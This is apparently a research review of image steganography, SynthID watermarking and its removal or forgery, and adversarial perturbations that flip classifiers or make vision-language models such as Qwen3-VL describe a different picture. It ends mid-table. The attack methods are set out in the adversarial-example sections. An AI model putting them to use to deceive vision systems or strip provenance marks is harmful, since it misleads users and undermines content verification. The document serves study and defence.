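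The training set was 10,000 photographs with random messages. After every 12 images, the training program adjusted the encoder and decoder together to lower the loss. Nobody specified which pixels should hold which bit. If a faint pattern in the encoder's output happened to help the decoder read one bit, the adjustments strengthened both the pattern and the decoder's response to it.

With no distortion between encoder and decoder, HiDDeN hid 52 bits in each 16-by-16-pixel greyscale patch, or about 0.2 bits per pixel, and its decoder misread fewer than one bit in 100,000. LSB replacement holds five times as much and makes no errors on an intact file.

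But their code is harder for outsiders to learn. Networks of the same design, trained from different random starting values, produced different patterns. A steganalysis program with access to the exact trained network was right 98% of the time but did no better than chance against a network trained from other starting values.

### Making the message survive JPEG and cropping

A HiDDeN network trained only on intact images is as fragile as LSB replacement. After JPEG compression, its decoder got 50% of the bits right, the same as guessing. To make the message more robust, Zhu and colleagues distorted the stego images during training before passing them to the decoder. Training could then reduce the message error only if the encoder's patterns survived the distortion and the decoder could still read them.

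JPEG makes this difficult because it rounds. Training relies on calculating how the loss would change if a value moved slightly. With the rounding interval of 5 from the earlier example, JPEG stores coefficients of 12.1 and 12.2 both as 2. The small change doesn't affect the output, so the calculation can't show which direction would reduce the loss.

Zhu and colleagues therefore replaced JPEG with stand-ins that don't round. One keeps 25 of the 64 coefficients for brightness and 9 for each colour channel, all from the slower waves, and sets the rest to zero. Another deletes coefficients at random, most often those that JPEG rounds most coarsely. Networks trained with either stand-in also worked with real JPEG compression, and accuracy rose from 50% to 85%. This is good evidence that the ability comes from the training objective, since whether networks of the same design can read the message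 depends on what they were trained on.

To survive cropping, a message has to be spread across the whole image. The encoder receives a copy of the full message at every pixel, so it can write any bit anywhere, and the decoder averages what it detects across the whole image, whatever its size. The harshest training condition kept only a random square covering 3.5% of the image's area, about 24 by 24 pixels out of 128 by 128. The network still learned to recover the message with high accuracy.

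All this repetition uses up capacity. The networks trained to withstand distortion hid 30 bits in a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels. At the rate of 52 bits per 256 values, the same image would have held about 10,000. (Zhu and colleagues chose the length of 30 bits, so it isn't necessarily the most that would have fitted.)

A simplified calculation shows why repetition helps. The image has 49,152 colour values, or about 1,638 per bit. If each bit shifts its 1,638 values by one step in a known pattern, the shifts add up to 1,638. Random noise with a standard deviation of 10 steps adds up to about 10 × √1,638 ≈ 405, so the bit can be read. With five values per bit, the shifts add up to 5 and the noise to about 22, so the bit is lost. Patchwork uses the same principle, but its pattern comes from a key instead of a trained network.

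The changes also become larger. The table gives the average quality of the brightness channel, with the typical error worked out from it:

| Distortion in training | PSNR | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6 dB | 1.5 steps |
| Blur | 40.6 dB | 2.4 steps |
| Cropping to 3.5% | 35.2 dB | 4.4 steps |
| A mixture of all types | 33.6 dB | 5.4 steps |
| JPEG, fixed selection of coefficients | 30.1 dB | 8.0 steps |
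| JPEG, random deletion | 28.8 dB | 9.3 steps |

The last four are below the 39 decibels that watermark researchers often treat as the minimum, though Zhu and colleagues describe their images as visually indistinguishable from the covers. One network trained on images that kept only a square region of the stego image and had cover pixels everywhere else. It reached 47.2 decibels in brightness, better than with no distortion, but its colour channels were several decibels worse, apparently because it had moved much of the signal into colour.

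At 85% accuracy, all 30 bits would be correct less than 1% of the time if errors were independent. Error-correcting codes add extra bits to repair mistakes, but in a preliminary test by Zhu and colleagues, one such code was reliable only when at least 95% of the bits were correct, and mostly failed at 90%. HiDDeN did worse than Digimarc, a commercial watermark, against blur and JPEG, but better against severe cropping and scattered pixel replacement. When only 10% of the stego image's pixels remained, Digimarc failed completely, while HiDDeN networks trained for that kind of damage still got at least 95% of the bits right.

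### What SynthID's decoder decides

The most widely used descendant of this approach is SynthID, an invisible watermark that identifies pictures as AI-generated. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind built it. Google announces that the mark is there, so it isn't strictly steganography. The encoder adds the mark to a finished picture, so one watermark works for all of Google's image generators.

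The decoder's main task is to decide whether the mark is present. In the formal description, training minimises

average of [ loss(g(t(f(x))), marked) + loss(g(t(x)), unmarked) ]

on the condition that the marked picture f(x) differs from the original x by no more than a set perceptual limit. Here *f* is the encoder, *g* the decoder and *t* a randomly chosen edit, such as a crop or a colour filter. The decoder has to recognise edited marked pictures and also reject edited pictures with no mark. Reading a message from the watermark is a separate task with a separate objective.

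To decide whether a picture is marked, the system compares its decoder score with the scores of pictures known to be marked or unmarked. Suppose 4 of 9,999 unmarked pictures score at least as high as the picture in question. The probability of an unmarked picture scoring this high is then at most about (4 + 1)/10,000 = 0.05%. The same calculation with marked pictures shows whether the score is unusually low for a marked picture. If the evidence is unclear, the system can give no verdict.

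A mark is hardest to hide in plain pictures. Gowal and colleagues had trouble with black and white images, logos with few colours, and slow gradients, where people notice banding. They suggest leaving nearly uniform images unmarked. During development, team members compared marked and unmarked pictures side by side, zooming in as they liked. The goal was that they would pick the marked one no more than about 60% of the time. For the published tests, outside raters looked for flaws in single pictures, because ordinary users rarely have the original for comparison.

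### Reported robustness

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, a version of SynthID for outside partners, on 10,000 photographs with 30 kinds of everyday edit. The table shows how often it and three rival systems detected their own marks, with the detection threshold set for an average of 0.1% false alarms under the harshest edits. Of the rivals, WAM and VideoSeal come from Meta, and StegaStamp is an older academic system.

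| | Payload | No edits | Random strength | Harshest strength | Harshest combined edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-O | 136 bits | 100% | 99.98% | 99.7% | 98.1% |
| WAM | 32 bits | 100% | 90.6% | 83.4% | 56.0% |
| VideoSeal 1.0 | 256 bits | 99.98% | 88.8% | 76.8% | 31.2% |
| StegaStamp | 100 bits | 100% | 72.5% | 66.7% | 27.5% |

SynthID's developers chose these edits and trained the system on a wide range of similar ones, so the test probably favours it. The choice of edits matters because a decoder can handle one kind of damage very well and perform very poorly on another that people would consider just as mild. StegaStamp, for example, detected its mark 100% of the time after added noise or loss of image quality, but only about 25% of the time after spatial edits, the group that includes cropping and rotation.

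SynthID-O hides 136 bits in a 512-by-512-pixel image, enough for about 17 characters. After edits of random strength, 99.59% of the bits were correct. If the errors were independent, the whole message would be correct only about 57% of the time. The real figure is probably higher because errors tend to cluster in badly damaged images, but Gowal and colleagues still recommend spare bits for correcting errors.

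### Attempts to remove or forge the mark

The test results above concern everyday edits, and deliberate attacks are harder to withstand. Gowal and colleagues say perfect security is impossible and aim to make attacks difficult and expensive. Google keeps the encoder and decoder private, which makes it harder for attackers to test altered images against them. It can also update the decoder after a new attack, but it can't change the marks in pictures that people have already downloaded.

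Independent evidence on SynthID is still limited. *MarkNull* (2026) reports that SynthID withstood one removal method but failed badly against more advanced ones. The test used only 20 pictures and relied on answers from the Gemini app because Google's detection code isn't public. Gemini combines the watermark check with its own reasoning, according to Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*, so its answer doesn't directly report the decoder's score.

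*Beyond Generation* (2026) cites work by Han and colleagues in which even basic edits weakened the SynthID signal. This doesn't necessarily contradict Google's figures, because a weakened signal can still be above the threshold.

A forger instead tries to put the mark on a picture that AI didn't make, for example to discredit a genuine photograph. Copying a mark is easiest when it looks the same in every picture. *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models* (2025) forged two other learned watermarks, CIN and MBRS, by averaging images, and found that a mark that varies with the picture is still easy to forge if the decoder ignores the picture. Gowal and colleagues train SynthID so that a mark taken from one picture is unlikely to work on another. They also suggest comparing a picture with a database of images that Google's models made.

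### SynthID in use

Google announced SynthID in August 2023. *SynthID Detector* (Kohli, 2025) introduced an online checking service in May 2025, at first open only to a small group of testers. By then Google had watermarked more than 10 billion pieces of content. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI, Nvidia, Eleven Labs, And More To Adopt Google’s SynthID Watermarking Technology* (2026) reports that a year later the total was over 100 billion images and videos, and that people had used the Gemini app's check 50 million times.

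OpenAI adopted SynthID for its images in May 2026 (*Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*, 2026). It combines the watermark with C2PA metadata, a signed record attached to the file. The metadata can hold much more information about an image's origin, but OpenAI expects the watermark to better survive changes such as screenshots. OpenAI tells developers only that the watermark "may survive some transformations", which is more cautious than Google's test results.

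In August 2026, Google began letting users remove the visible watermark from AI content, while the invisible one stays (Bonk, 2026, *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content*). Viewers of such a picture then need software to find the mark.

That software became available to everyone in October 2026, when *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) announced a public website for checking files. According to IBTimes Australia's *Google Launches SynthID Detector Worldwide*, the site recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao, with Apple to follow. Google's total had reached 180 billion images and videos, and the detector was handling about a million requests a day. At the 0.1% false-alarm rate from the published tests, a million unmarked files would produce about 1,000 false alarms, though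 the public service may use a stricter threshold.

The detector finds only SynthID's own mark, so a negative result doesn't show that a picture is authentic. The picture may have come from an AI generator that doesn't use SynthID. IBTimes Australia points out that a positive result doesn't show whether AI made the whole picture or someone used it to edit a real photograph.

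## One-step changes that alter a classifier's answer

Training adjusted the weights of HiDDeN's decoder until it could read faint patterns. Someone can instead keep a trained network's weights fixed and adjust a picture until the network gives a wrong answer. Researchers call such a picture an *adversarial example* and the changes an *adversarial perturbation*. The picture holds no message, but changing each pixel value by one step can be enough to change the answer.

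### The panda photograph

The best-known example comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, an image classifier from the same year, labelled correctly, and moved its pixel values up or down by 0.007. People see no difference, but GoogLeNet labelled the new picture a gibbon. The size 0.007 matches one step of an 8-bit image on the decimal scale that GoogLeNet uses. (On a scale from 0 to 1, one step is 0.0039, so GoogLeNet's scale must be almost twice as wide.)

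All the changes are the same size, so the effect depends entirely on which values go up and which go down. Goodfellow and colleagues choose the directions with the *fast gradient sign method*:

η = ε × sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here *x* is the picture, *y* its correct label, θ the network's weights and η the perturbation. *J* is the loss, the number that training tries to lower, which is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The gradient ∇ₓ J lists, for every pixel value, how quickly the loss would rise if that value went up. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, and ε sets the size of the change to each pixel value, here one step.

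The method changes each pixel value by one step, up or down, in whichever direction increases the network's error. Training uses the same kind of calculation to decide how to change the weights. A single calculation gives the directions for the whole picture, but it requires access to the network's weights.

### How tiny changes add up

Imagine a unit that computes one weighted sum over a whole picture of 224 by 224 pixels. It has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average size of its weights is 0.01. To raise its output, an attacker raises the values with positive weights and lowers the ones with negative weights. Four of the inputs might look like this:

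| Weight | Change | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | up one step | +0.000047 |
| −0.008 | down one step | +0.000031 |
| 0.005 | up one step | +0.000020 |
| −0.015 | down one step | +0.000059 |

Together these four add only 0.00016. But every change pushes the output in the same direction, so the total keeps growing with the number of inputs:

aligned changes: (1/255) × 0.01 × 150,528 ≈ 5.9

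If the attacker chose the directions by tossing a coin, most of the effects would cancel, and the typical total would grow only with the square root of the number of inputs:

random changes: (1/255) × 0.01 × √150,528 ≈ 0.015

Suppose the output is the classifier's score for "gibbon". Classifiers usually turn scores into probabilities with an exponential function, so adding 5.9 to this score multiplies the odds of "gibbon" against any other label by about 365. Odds of 1 to 100 become better than 3 to 1. The random changes raise the odds by about 1.5%.

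Goodfellow and colleagues call this effect "accidental steganography". A weighted sum responds to whatever lines up best with its weights, even when the picture contains far stronger signals. They add that a classifier should not respond to such small changes, since an 8-bit file already discards any detail finer than a step.

The panda is a single example, so it doesn't show how often a one-step change is enough. The error rates in "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" come from much larger changes. In its test on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, pixel values were changed by a quarter of the full range, or about 64 steps. People can still read the digits because the pictures are almost purely black and white, but one network got 89.4% of them wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

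### Limits of the linear explanation

This account was generally accepted by 2016, according to *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), which proposed a different one. The accepted account treats the whole network as one weighted sum, at least for pictures close to the original. Real networks contain many layers of sums with bends between them. For example, a common kind of unit outputs zero whenever its sum is negative. The network behaves like a single weighted sum as long as no unit crosses its bend, but each crossing changes the effective weights.

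*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found many such crossings between a picture and its adversarial version, and the fast gradient sign direction tended to have more of them than random directions did. The networks it examined are therefore not linear around the picture, although the fast gradient sign method assumes they are. The method may still work because the effective weights can change somewhat while most of them keep their signs.

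The figure of 5.9 is also hard to interpret without knowing how large the unit's outputs normally are, and those can grow with the number of inputs too. And the account doesn't explain why training produces weights that respond to patterns people can't recognise.

The linear explanation does better at explaining why an adversarial example made for one network often fools others. Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that networks trained on the same task all come to resemble the same linear classifier. They tested one network's adversarial digits on a simple linear classifier and a strongly nonlinear model. Among the digits that both the network and the linear classifier got wrong, the two chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. The same comparison with the nonlinear model gave 54.3%. They acknowledge that linearity doesn't explain all the shared mistakes.

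### Real patterns that people can't see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) offer a rival explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argue that photographs contain faint patterns that help predict what the photographs show. Training rewards a network only for correct labels, so the network uses these patterns as readily as it uses ears or tails. An adversarial perturbation replaces the faint patterns of one class with those of another.

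They define a feature as any number computed from the picture. With only two classes, such as cats (y = +1) and dogs (y = −1), they distinguish two properties:

useful: the average of y × f(x) is above zero

robust: the average of the lowest value that y × f(x + δ) can take is still above zero

where δ is any change that the attacker may make. Suppose a feature averages 0.3 for cats and −0.3 for dogs, and an attacker can shift it by 0.5. The feature is useful, because its average of y × f(x) is 0.3. But it isn't robust, because the attacker can bring that average down to −0.2, and the feature then points to the wrong animal.

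To test whether such features are real, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks completely mislabelled. For example, they slightly altered a picture of a dog until an ordinary classifier labelled it a cat, then stored it with the label "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels. If the changes had exploited meaningless quirks of the first classifier, the new network should have learned nothing useful.

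On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the new network got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. The wrong labels in that version were random, so a little of the score could have come from visible features that the perturbations had slightly strengthened. A second version ruled this out by giving every image in a class the same wrong label. If every dog has the label "cat", a network that learns from visible features will call real dogs cats. The network trained on this version still got 43.7% right, so it must have learned from the faint patterns.

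This is strong evidence that at least some adversarial perturbations consist of useful patterns. It also gives another reason why adversarial examples fool several networks, since networks trained on similar photographs will find the same patterns. Among five network designs compared, those that learned best from the mislabelled pictures were also fooled most often by the original classifier's adversarial examples.

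The features account doesn't cover every case. Ilyas and colleagues themselves cite work by Nakkiran, who built adversarial examples from which a new network can't learn anything that generalises. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", blind spots in one particular set of weights. The features account is also largely compatible with the linear account, since it explains why the weights respond to tiny changes at all, while the linear account explains how those changes can have a large total effect.

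### Hidden messages and optimised changes

The changes made by an ordinary hidden message aren't aligned this way. An encrypted message that fills the last bit of every pixel value typically shifts the hypothetical unit's output by only 0.011. The optimised perturbation makes twice as many changes but shifts the output about 550 times as far.

A program that reads last bits would get nothing meaningful from the perturbation. If the picture already held a message, moving every value one step up or down would reverse all the last bits, just as brightening the picture by one step does, and a reader could flip them back. Values already at 0 or 255 may have no room to move, which would cause a few errors. The same perturbation can therefore change a classifier's answer while leaving a hidden message almost entirely recoverable.

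This makes it surprising that *Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Vision Models Against Steganographic Perturbations* (Shukri, Qutub and colleagues, July 2026) reports a clear loss of accuracy from hidden data alone. The researchers compared four classifiers on clean and stego images: two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B4, and two models that cut the picture into patches, ViT and the CLIP encoder.

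| | Clean | Stego | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 85% | 78% | 7 points |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 88% | 84% | 4 points |
| ViT-B/16 | 87% | 85% | 2 points |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 86% | 84% | 2 points |

Shukri and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks are more sensitive because they begin with small local details, while the other two combine information from the whole picture. They also report that hiding data in a picture of a bird lowered ResNet-50's confidence from 55% to 30%, whereas for pictures it recognised with 99% confidence, the figure fell only to 95%. Small disturbances may mostly affect borderline cases.

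But the study has serious problems. According to its conclusion, CLIP and EfficientNet showed no loss and the changes in ViT and ResNet were "baffling performance improvements", which contradicts its results. The text also switches between EfficientNet-B4 and the smaller B0. It describes the pictures both as CIFAR-10 and as a custom collection, which matters because all of them were resized to 224 by 224 pixels. Enlarging CIFAR-10's 32-by-32-pixel pictures spreads each altered pixel over an area about seven pixels wide, while shrinking larger photographs would erase most one-step changes.

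The reported statistics are also inconsistent. The evaluation used 1,000 samples, balanced between clean and stego. If that means 500 of each, a drop of two percentage points is 10 pictures, for which the significance test that Shukri and colleagues used couldn't give a p-value below about 0.002. They report p-values below 0.001 for all four models.

Even if the drops are real, changes to the last bits probably didn't cause them. The results combine three hiding methods, and only one is LSB replacement. LSB replacement used a quarter of the pixels, so about one value in eight changed by one step, which would shift the hypothetical unit's output by only about 0.005. The other methods altered frequency coefficients or used a neural network, and could make larger changes. Separating these causes would require results for each method and a control with random noise of the same strength, but the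 study describes neither.

### Vision-language models at one to eight steps

Optimised changes of this size also alter the output of models that answer in words. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) cites work from 2023 in which one-step changes gave an attacker full control over a model's captions. It also cites a later study in which neither higher image resolution nor a larger language model made vision-language models more robust.

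Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026), in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, set a stricter test, in which the model has to describe a different picture altogether. They adjusted the pixel values of a source picture, such as a dog, so that each of its visual tokens became as similar as possible to the token at the same position in a target picture, such as a cat. Their main model was Qwen3-VL, whose weights anyone can download.

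A replacement counted as full only if the model named the target as the main object, confirmed that the target was present, and denied that the source was present. Each question started a new conversation. The table shows results for 469 pairs of images and 128 pairs of short videos.

| | Largest change | Model confirms the target | Full replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 1 step | – | almost none |
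| Images | 2 steps | 35.0% | 8.7% |
| Images | 4 steps | 80.6% | 38.2% |
| Images | 8 steps | 98.3% | 64.4% |
| Videos | 1 step | 70.3% | 35.9% |

The older Qwen2.5-VL gave similar results on images. When a replacement was incomplete, the model often merged the two pictures into one plausible scene. It described one altered film clip as a woman outdoors peeling something with a knife. The woman and the setting came from the source, and the peeling came from the target, a video of someone peeling potatoes. When asked for the main object or activity, the model answered "banana", which appeared in neither video.

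The video result is striking because no value changed by more than one step. The linear account suggests this is partly because a video has many more pixel values than an image. The amount of input can't be the whole explanation, though, because the success rate varied by less than 8% when Zhang and colleagues sampled from one frame every two seconds to four frames per second. The images and videos also came from different collections, and the videos may have been easier to replace.

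Zhang and colleagues measured these figures under conditions that favour an attacker. They had the model's weights and supplied the pictures at the exact resolution they had optimised for. They didn't test whether the changes survive recompression or work on other models. They used another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to score all the answers and didn't check its scores against human judgement.

### What adversarial training recovers and costs

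The main defence is *adversarial training*, in which the network trains on pictures altered to fool it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, write the goal as

minimise over the weights: average of [ maximum over permitted changes: loss(x + δ, y) ]

The inner part finds the most damaging change within the permitted size, and the outer part adjusts the weights so that the network still classifies the image correctly.

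In the digit experiments, Goodfellow and colleagues used adversarial training to reduce the error on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. The error on unaltered digits also fell, from 0.94% to 0.84%. Training on random noise of the same size hardly helped, because random changes rarely line up with the weights. The error on adversarial examples was 86.2% with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another. When the adversarially trained network made a mistake, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

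Adversarial training takes much more computing for large models because finding damaging changes requires several rounds of calculation for every training picture. With three rounds, training takes roughly four times as much computing. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) nevertheless trained a version of CLIP adversarially on about 5.1 billion samples, then 512 million and 128 million more in two later stages. Teaching one of its vision-language models to follow instructions took another day and a half on four machines with eight graphics processors each.

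Fine-tuning only the vision encoder and putting it back into the model takes less compute. One such method, FARE, trains the encoder to give an altered picture nearly the same features as the original. Wang and colleagues also train the encoder so that the altered picture still matches its caption.

*Robust-LLaVA* (2025) compares several encoders inside LLaVA, an open vision-language model that normally uses CLIP. Scores on one of its tests show both the benefit and the cost:

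| Encoder | No attack | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 75.7 | 34.7 | 34.8 | 33.8 |
| FARE | 66.7 | 44.7 | 42.5 | 39.7 |
| Robust-LLaVA | 68.0 | 59.9 | 52.1 | 41.3 |

Two-step changes were enough to do almost all the damage to ordinary CLIP. Robust-LLaVA's large robust encoder recovers 25 points at that size, but loses nearly 8 points on unaltered pictures. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar tradeoff in captioning. Under four-step changes, LLaVA's score fell from 100.3 to 9.6 with one encoder and from 87.6 to 55.0 with another.

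Adversarial training should also make it harder for the encoder to preserve hidden messages. Training an encoder to produce the same features for all changes of up to four steps in effect trains it to produce the same features for all LSB messages.

### A small effect on people

People are also somewhat susceptible to such changes. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed participants two altered versions of the same picture, such as an omelette. One was altered to make neural networks more likely to call it a cat, and the other was altered towards a different class, such as a truck. With no time limit, participants had to choose which version looked more like a cat or, in other rounds, more like a truck.

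With changes of at most two steps, the participants chose the networks' favoured version 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network that wasn't used to make the changes chose it 85.3% of the time. The human effect is tiny, but with 389 participants it is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.002), and it grew with the size of the changes. Veerabadran and colleagues didn't test single-step changes.

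Participants chose differently between the same two pictures depending on the question, so they can't simply have preferred the less distorted one. In another experiment, one version had the calculated perturbation and the other had a mirror image of that perturbation, which contains the same changes in the wrong places. Participants again leaned slightly towards the version the networks favoured.

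Earlier evidence was mixed. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* found that people could often predict how a network would label images designed to fool it. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that people's agreement with the network dropped to near chance once the experimenters controlled the choice of images and answers. Many of the images in this debate looked plainly strange, so it has limited bearing on two-step changes.

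Even with changes of 16 steps, participants made few errors when they only had to identify what a single picture showed. The effect appeared when the visible content gave them no reason to prefer either version. Perturbations from one type of network often followed edges in the picture, and people were more likely to choose the versions with stronger edges of this kind. This fits the banding results, in which small changes became visible when they lined up along an edge.

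### Influence without reading

None of these effects requires recovering data from the pixel values. GoogLeNet assigns one of 1,000 labels, so its label can convey at most about 10 bits, whereas the panda perturbation consists of about 150,000 separate choices between up and down. A vast number of other patterns would lead to the same label, so nobody could work out the pattern from the classifier's answer. In the weighted-sum example, a pattern with a quarter of the directions wrong still adds about 3 to the output, almost regardless of which quarter is wrong.

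Attacks that make a model output a chosen text come closer to reading. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which changes of up to four steps made LLaVA produce a fixed string 94% of the time. The model produces the string only because the attacker searched for pixel changes that have this effect on that particular model. The search doesn't give the model the ability to read a sentence stored in the last bits.

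Such control can also depend on the question. For comparison with their own method, Zhang and colleagues optimised pictures so that Qwen3-VL would name a target object when asked for the main object. It often did, but when asked to describe the same picture in one sentence, it usually did not describe the target as the main object. A model that had read the word "cat" in the pixel values could have reported it in answer to either question.

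## Traces of compression and camera model in CLIP's features

Ordinary photographs contain faint patterns left by the lens, the sensor and the software that saved the file. Nobody designed these patterns, unlike the panda perturbation, which was calculated to fool GoogLeNet. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) found that CLIP's features often reveal how a picture was compressed and what kind of camera took it. CLIP's training did not obviously require this information, since the captions it learned from rarely mention JPEG settings.

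### A small classifier on frozen features

Ramos and colleagues froze the weights of 47 trained encoders. To test for JPEG traces, they saved each training photograph at one of six settings, which combined a quality of 75, 85 or 95 with full or reduced colour resolution. They chose the setting at random so that it was unrelated to the picture's content. Each encoder then turned each picture into a single feature vector, and a *linear classifier* learned to predict the setting from that vector, a method called *linear probing*.

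The classifier computes one weighted sum per setting and picks the highest:

score for setting k = wₖ · f + bₖ

where *f* is the feature vector, and the weights wₖ and the constant bₖ are what the classifier learns. For the CLIP model ViT-L/14, *f* has 768 entries, so the classifier has 6 × 768 + 6 = 4,614 adjustable numbers, compared with about 304 million in the encoder. A classifier this simple can't analyse compression by itself. If it succeeds, the encoder has already turned the traces into something a weighted sum can pick up.

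A linear classifier's success at reading the traces from the features doesn't show that the encoder relies on them for its own task, or that an assistant built on the encoder could report them. If the classifier's accuracy is near chance, the features could still hold the information in a form that a linear classifier can't use, although Ramos and colleagues take such accuracy as a sign that the features don't encode it.

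### Accuracy for each trace

To test for camera traces, Ramos and colleagues collected 356,459 photographs from Flickr with their Exif data, a record in the file header of the camera and its settings. The encoders received only the pixels, and the Exif data provided the correct answers. A classifier could infer some of these answers from what a photograph shows. The blog post *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* points out that night photographs often use a high ISO (a setting for the sensor's sensitivity to light). A classifier could get the ISO right just by telling night from day.

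Ramos and colleagues therefore covered the middle 95% of each picture, leaving a frame about three pixels wide in a 224 by 224 image. The encoders could no longer recognise what the pictures showed. No photographer's work appeared in both the training and the test set.

| Trace | Possible answers | Guessing | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG setting | 6 | 16.7% | above 80% for the best vision-language encoders |
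| Sharpening | 3 | 33.3% | above 80% for the best vision-language encoders |
| Amount of resizing | 3 | 33.3% | above 80% for the best vision-language encoders |
| Camera maker | 9 | 11.1% | above 20% for all vision-language encoders, above 30% for some |
| Smartphone or other camera | 2 | 50% | above 70% for most vision-language encoders |
| Camera model | 88 | 1.1% | below 8% for all encoders |

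The last two rows come from the original conference version of the study, which covered 90% of each picture, and the camera maker row comes from a later revision. The resizing method was the hardest processing trace to identify, though the best encoders still scored well above the 25% expected from guessing. Exposure time, aperture and ISO left only weak traces. In the conference version, no encoder reached 16% on any of them, compared with about 6% for guessing.

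Some of these traces are visible. The strongest sharpening setting quadruples the difference between a pixel and its blurred surroundings, so a pixel of 200 in surroundings of 198 becomes 206. Many people would probably notice this along edges. The JPEG settings are subtler, since even the lowest quality, 75, is common on the web.

### Encoders that keep the traces

The 47 encoders fall into three groups by training. Twenty-four are vision-language encoders like CLIP, which learned from captions. Eleven are supervised encoders, which learned to predict category labels. The other twelve, including DINOv2, are *self-supervised* and learned from images alone.

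Vision-language encoders retained processing traces best, and self-supervised encoders retained them worst. Among the supervised encoders, a convolutional design called ConvNeXt also did well. The camera results are less clear. Self-supervised encoders were mostly near chance in the conference version, but in the revision the gaps narrowed and they did best on some camera traces. In the conference version, the pictures were partly covered before each encoder cropped them, so some encoders may have received less of the uncovered area than others.

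### Effects on search and classification

Image search usually ranks pictures by how similar their feature vectors are to that of the query. If the vectors also reflect processing, a picture can rank higher just because someone saved it in the same way. Suppose the query is a dog saved at quality 75. Another dog, saved at quality 95, has a similarity of 0.60. A cat has a similarity of 0.55 from its content, but it was also saved at quality 75, which adds 0.08. The cat comes first with 0.63. (These numbers are invented.)

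Ramos and colleagues tested this by classifying each ImageNet picture according to its ten nearest neighbours. They gave pictures of the correct class the same JPEG setting as the test picture and all the others a different one, then reversed the arrangement. In one example from a vision-language ConvNeXt, four of the ten neighbours belonged to the correct class when every picture had the same setting. The number rose to eight when only the correct class shared the test picture's setting, and fell to two when only the other classes did.

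These arrangements are deliberately extreme. With random settings, accuracy was typically only slightly lower than with uniform settings. JPEG compression had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing. Self-supervised encoders were the least affected.

To test the effect of camera type, Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes twice from the same angle, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. An encoder had to find the second photograph of a scene given the first. Every encoder did worse when all the wrong answers came from the same type of camera as the query than when they came from the other type. One encoder went from being almost always right to being right less than 85% of the time. Phones and older cameras can also differ visibly in colour and sharpness, so this test doesn't isolate traces that people can't see.

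### Why training preserves them

Ramos and colleagues suspected that the self-supervised encoders had lost the traces through *augmentation*, random changes to the training images. DINOv2's training, for example, changes images' colours, blurs them or turns them grey, and optimises the network to give altered versions of the same picture similar features. This removes some of the fine detail that would reveal the processing.

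To check, they trained CLIP-style encoders with and without these changes to colour and sharpness. Training with the changes greatly reduced the processing traces and, less consistently, the camera traces. But SigLIP, another vision-language encoder, doesn't use heavy augmentation and still keeps weaker JPEG traces than CLIP, so augmentation can't be the only factor.

Augmentation explains how an encoder loses traces, but not why training would create features that reveal them. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) argues that the traces help to predict labels and captions. In a large collection of captioned web images, photographs with captions about football tended to be taken at longer focal lengths than those with captions about plots of land, so a trace of the lens is a weak clue to the caption. Training reinforces any clue that improves predictions, as it does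 with the faint patterns that Ilyas and colleagues studied.

Stojnić and colleagues tested this by controlling how well JPEG settings predicted ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They assigned each class one of 22 settings. With probability *p*, a training picture got its class's setting, and otherwise a random one, so the chance that it ended up with its class's setting was

p + (1 − p)/22

At *p* = 0.5 this is 52%. At *p* = 1 the setting always matches the class, but about 45 classes share each setting, so the network still has to use the content to tell those classes apart.

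They trained a separate network for each value of *p* and probed its features. At *p* = 0, the probe's accuracy on the JPEG setting was barely above chance. It rose with *p*, as did accuracy on traces that the experiment had not tied to the classes, such as resizing and the camera maker. Networks trained at high values of *p* recognised fewer objects in ordinary test pictures, but more in test pictures whose settings followed the training pattern. This is strong evidence that a link between traces and labels makes a network keep the traces, because the training sets differed mainly in that link.

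Probes at different depths of the network showed that ordinary training loses the traces in the deeper layers. Probe accuracy was already high after two of the five blocks of layers and rose further in the third. It then fell in a network trained on ordinary ImageNet pictures, but kept rising when the JPEG settings were strongly tied to the classes.

### Removing the traces

Stojnić and colleagues tried two remedies on a network trained on the original ImageNet. One was to alter colours, blur pictures or turn them grey during training. The other was to add a linear layer to the finished encoder and train it against a classifier that predicts the JPEG setting. The layer learns to keep its output close to the original features while making the classifier's predictions as uncertain as possible.

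| | JPEG setting named | Resizing named | Objects recognised | Effect of JPEG settings on recognition |
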